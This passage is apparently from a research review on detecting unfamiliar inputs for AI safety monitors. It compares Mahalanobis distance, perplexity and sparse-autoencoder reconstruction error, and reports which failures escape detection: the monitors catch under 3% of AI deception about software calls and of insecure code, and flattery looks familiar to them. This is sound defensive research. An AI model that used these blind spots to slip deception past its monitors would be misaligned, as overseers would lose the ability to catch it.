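| With Mahalanobis distance | 44.8 | 98.4 |
| With both | 45.7 | 97.8 |

*In percent, for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B. The first column averages over seven kinds of failure.*

Perplexity measures how improbable a conversation's tokens are to a language model trained on safe conversations. Adding both scores to the monitor raised the share of failures it caught by 6.9 percentage points. The gain did not require a large model: in another family of models, the best combination with 1.5 billion parameters matched or beat a guard model about 20 times as large. Results varied by type of failure. With both scores, the monitor caught 70% of the prompts written to defeat safety training, up from 46%, but under 3% of the insecure code and of the two kinds of deception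 about software calls.

Feng and colleagues explain why each score helps more with some failures than with others. The Mahalanobis distance uses the guard model's own activations, in which familiar conversations lie mostly along a line from safe to unsafe. Extreme flattery falls near that line, so it looks familiar, just as dogs looked like cats to a classifier whose training didn't require it to separate them. Insecure code and deception about software calls fall far from the line, and the distance brought its largest relative gains there, but from a baseline near zero. For example, adding the distance raised the share of insecure code caught from 0% to only 1.8%. Perplexity works best when many tokens are unusual, as in flattery. It is averaged over the whole conversation, so the few odd tokens in a lie about a software call barely change it. The energy score should have the same problem,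 since Suresh and colleagues also average it over each passage.

The Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4% of the Swahili chats, which are translations of safe conversations. If 2% of safe conversations were in a language flagged this often, the share of safe conversations flagged would rise from 1% to about 3%. Adding 20 Swahili examples to the detector's reference data reduced the false alarms on Swahili chats to 7.6% without lowering the share of failures caught. This repair is easy, but each new kind of harmless input has to cause false alarms before someone notices it and adds examples.

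### Unfamiliar to the model or to the autoencoder?

In the TinyStories experiment, the model and the SAE were trained on the same text. This is rarely possible with a large model, because its training data is enormous and often secret. When the SAE is trained on different text, its reconstruction error reflects how unusual an input is compared with that text, not with the model's training data.

*SAEs are highly dataset dependent* shows how much training data matters by comparing two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the same layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. One was trained on chats and the other on the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text.

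| SAE trained on | Tested on chats | Tested on the Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Chats | 57 features, 81.2% | 71 features, 74.2% |
| The Pile | 75 features, 75.4% | 63 features, 80.8% |

*Average number of active features, and share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction explains.*

The two SAEs give different indications of which text is unfamiliar, although the model is the same. On chats, the SAE trained on the Pile uses about 32% more features than the other and leaves about 30% more of the variance unexplained. A chat model has presumably been trained on plenty of both kinds of text, so neither result is much evidence of what is unfamiliar to the model itself.

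Suresh and colleagues' Llama results are open to the same doubt, because the SAE was trained on chats but tested on exam questions and stories. Comparing each text with a misspelled copy removes most of the problem. The problem would return in ordinary use, where a high score could simply mean that a document is not a chat.

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, found some evidence that the language model's own training data also affects reconstruction error. They trained SAEs on web text for six models. For the Gemma and Llama models, switching from web text to chats increased the unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching to the chat-tuned version of the model added another 2–3%. For the Qwen2.5 models, neither change had much effect. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the many conversations in Qwen's original training data. If they are right, the difference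 comes from the models, since all of the SAEs were trained on the same text. But the older Qwen model in the table above was also trained on conversations, and its SAEs were still sensitive to the change of text.

Cho and colleagues argue that the text used to train an SAE may itself be unfamiliar to the language model, so they train on text that the model generates from an empty prompt. For the Pythia models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, SAEs trained on generated text were more consistent between random seeds than SAEs trained on instruction datasets. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, two SAEs trained on generated text shared 29% of their features, compared with 13% to 22% for those trained on instruction datasets. In other models, generated text had no such advantage over ordinary web text and was usually slightly worse.

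Text generated by the model would give a detector a reference set even when the original training data is secret. But the detector could then flag inputs that resemble the training data but differ from the model's output. For example, a chat model's training data contains many misspelled questions and its output contains few, so an SAE trained on that output might flag an ordinary user's typos as unfamiliar.
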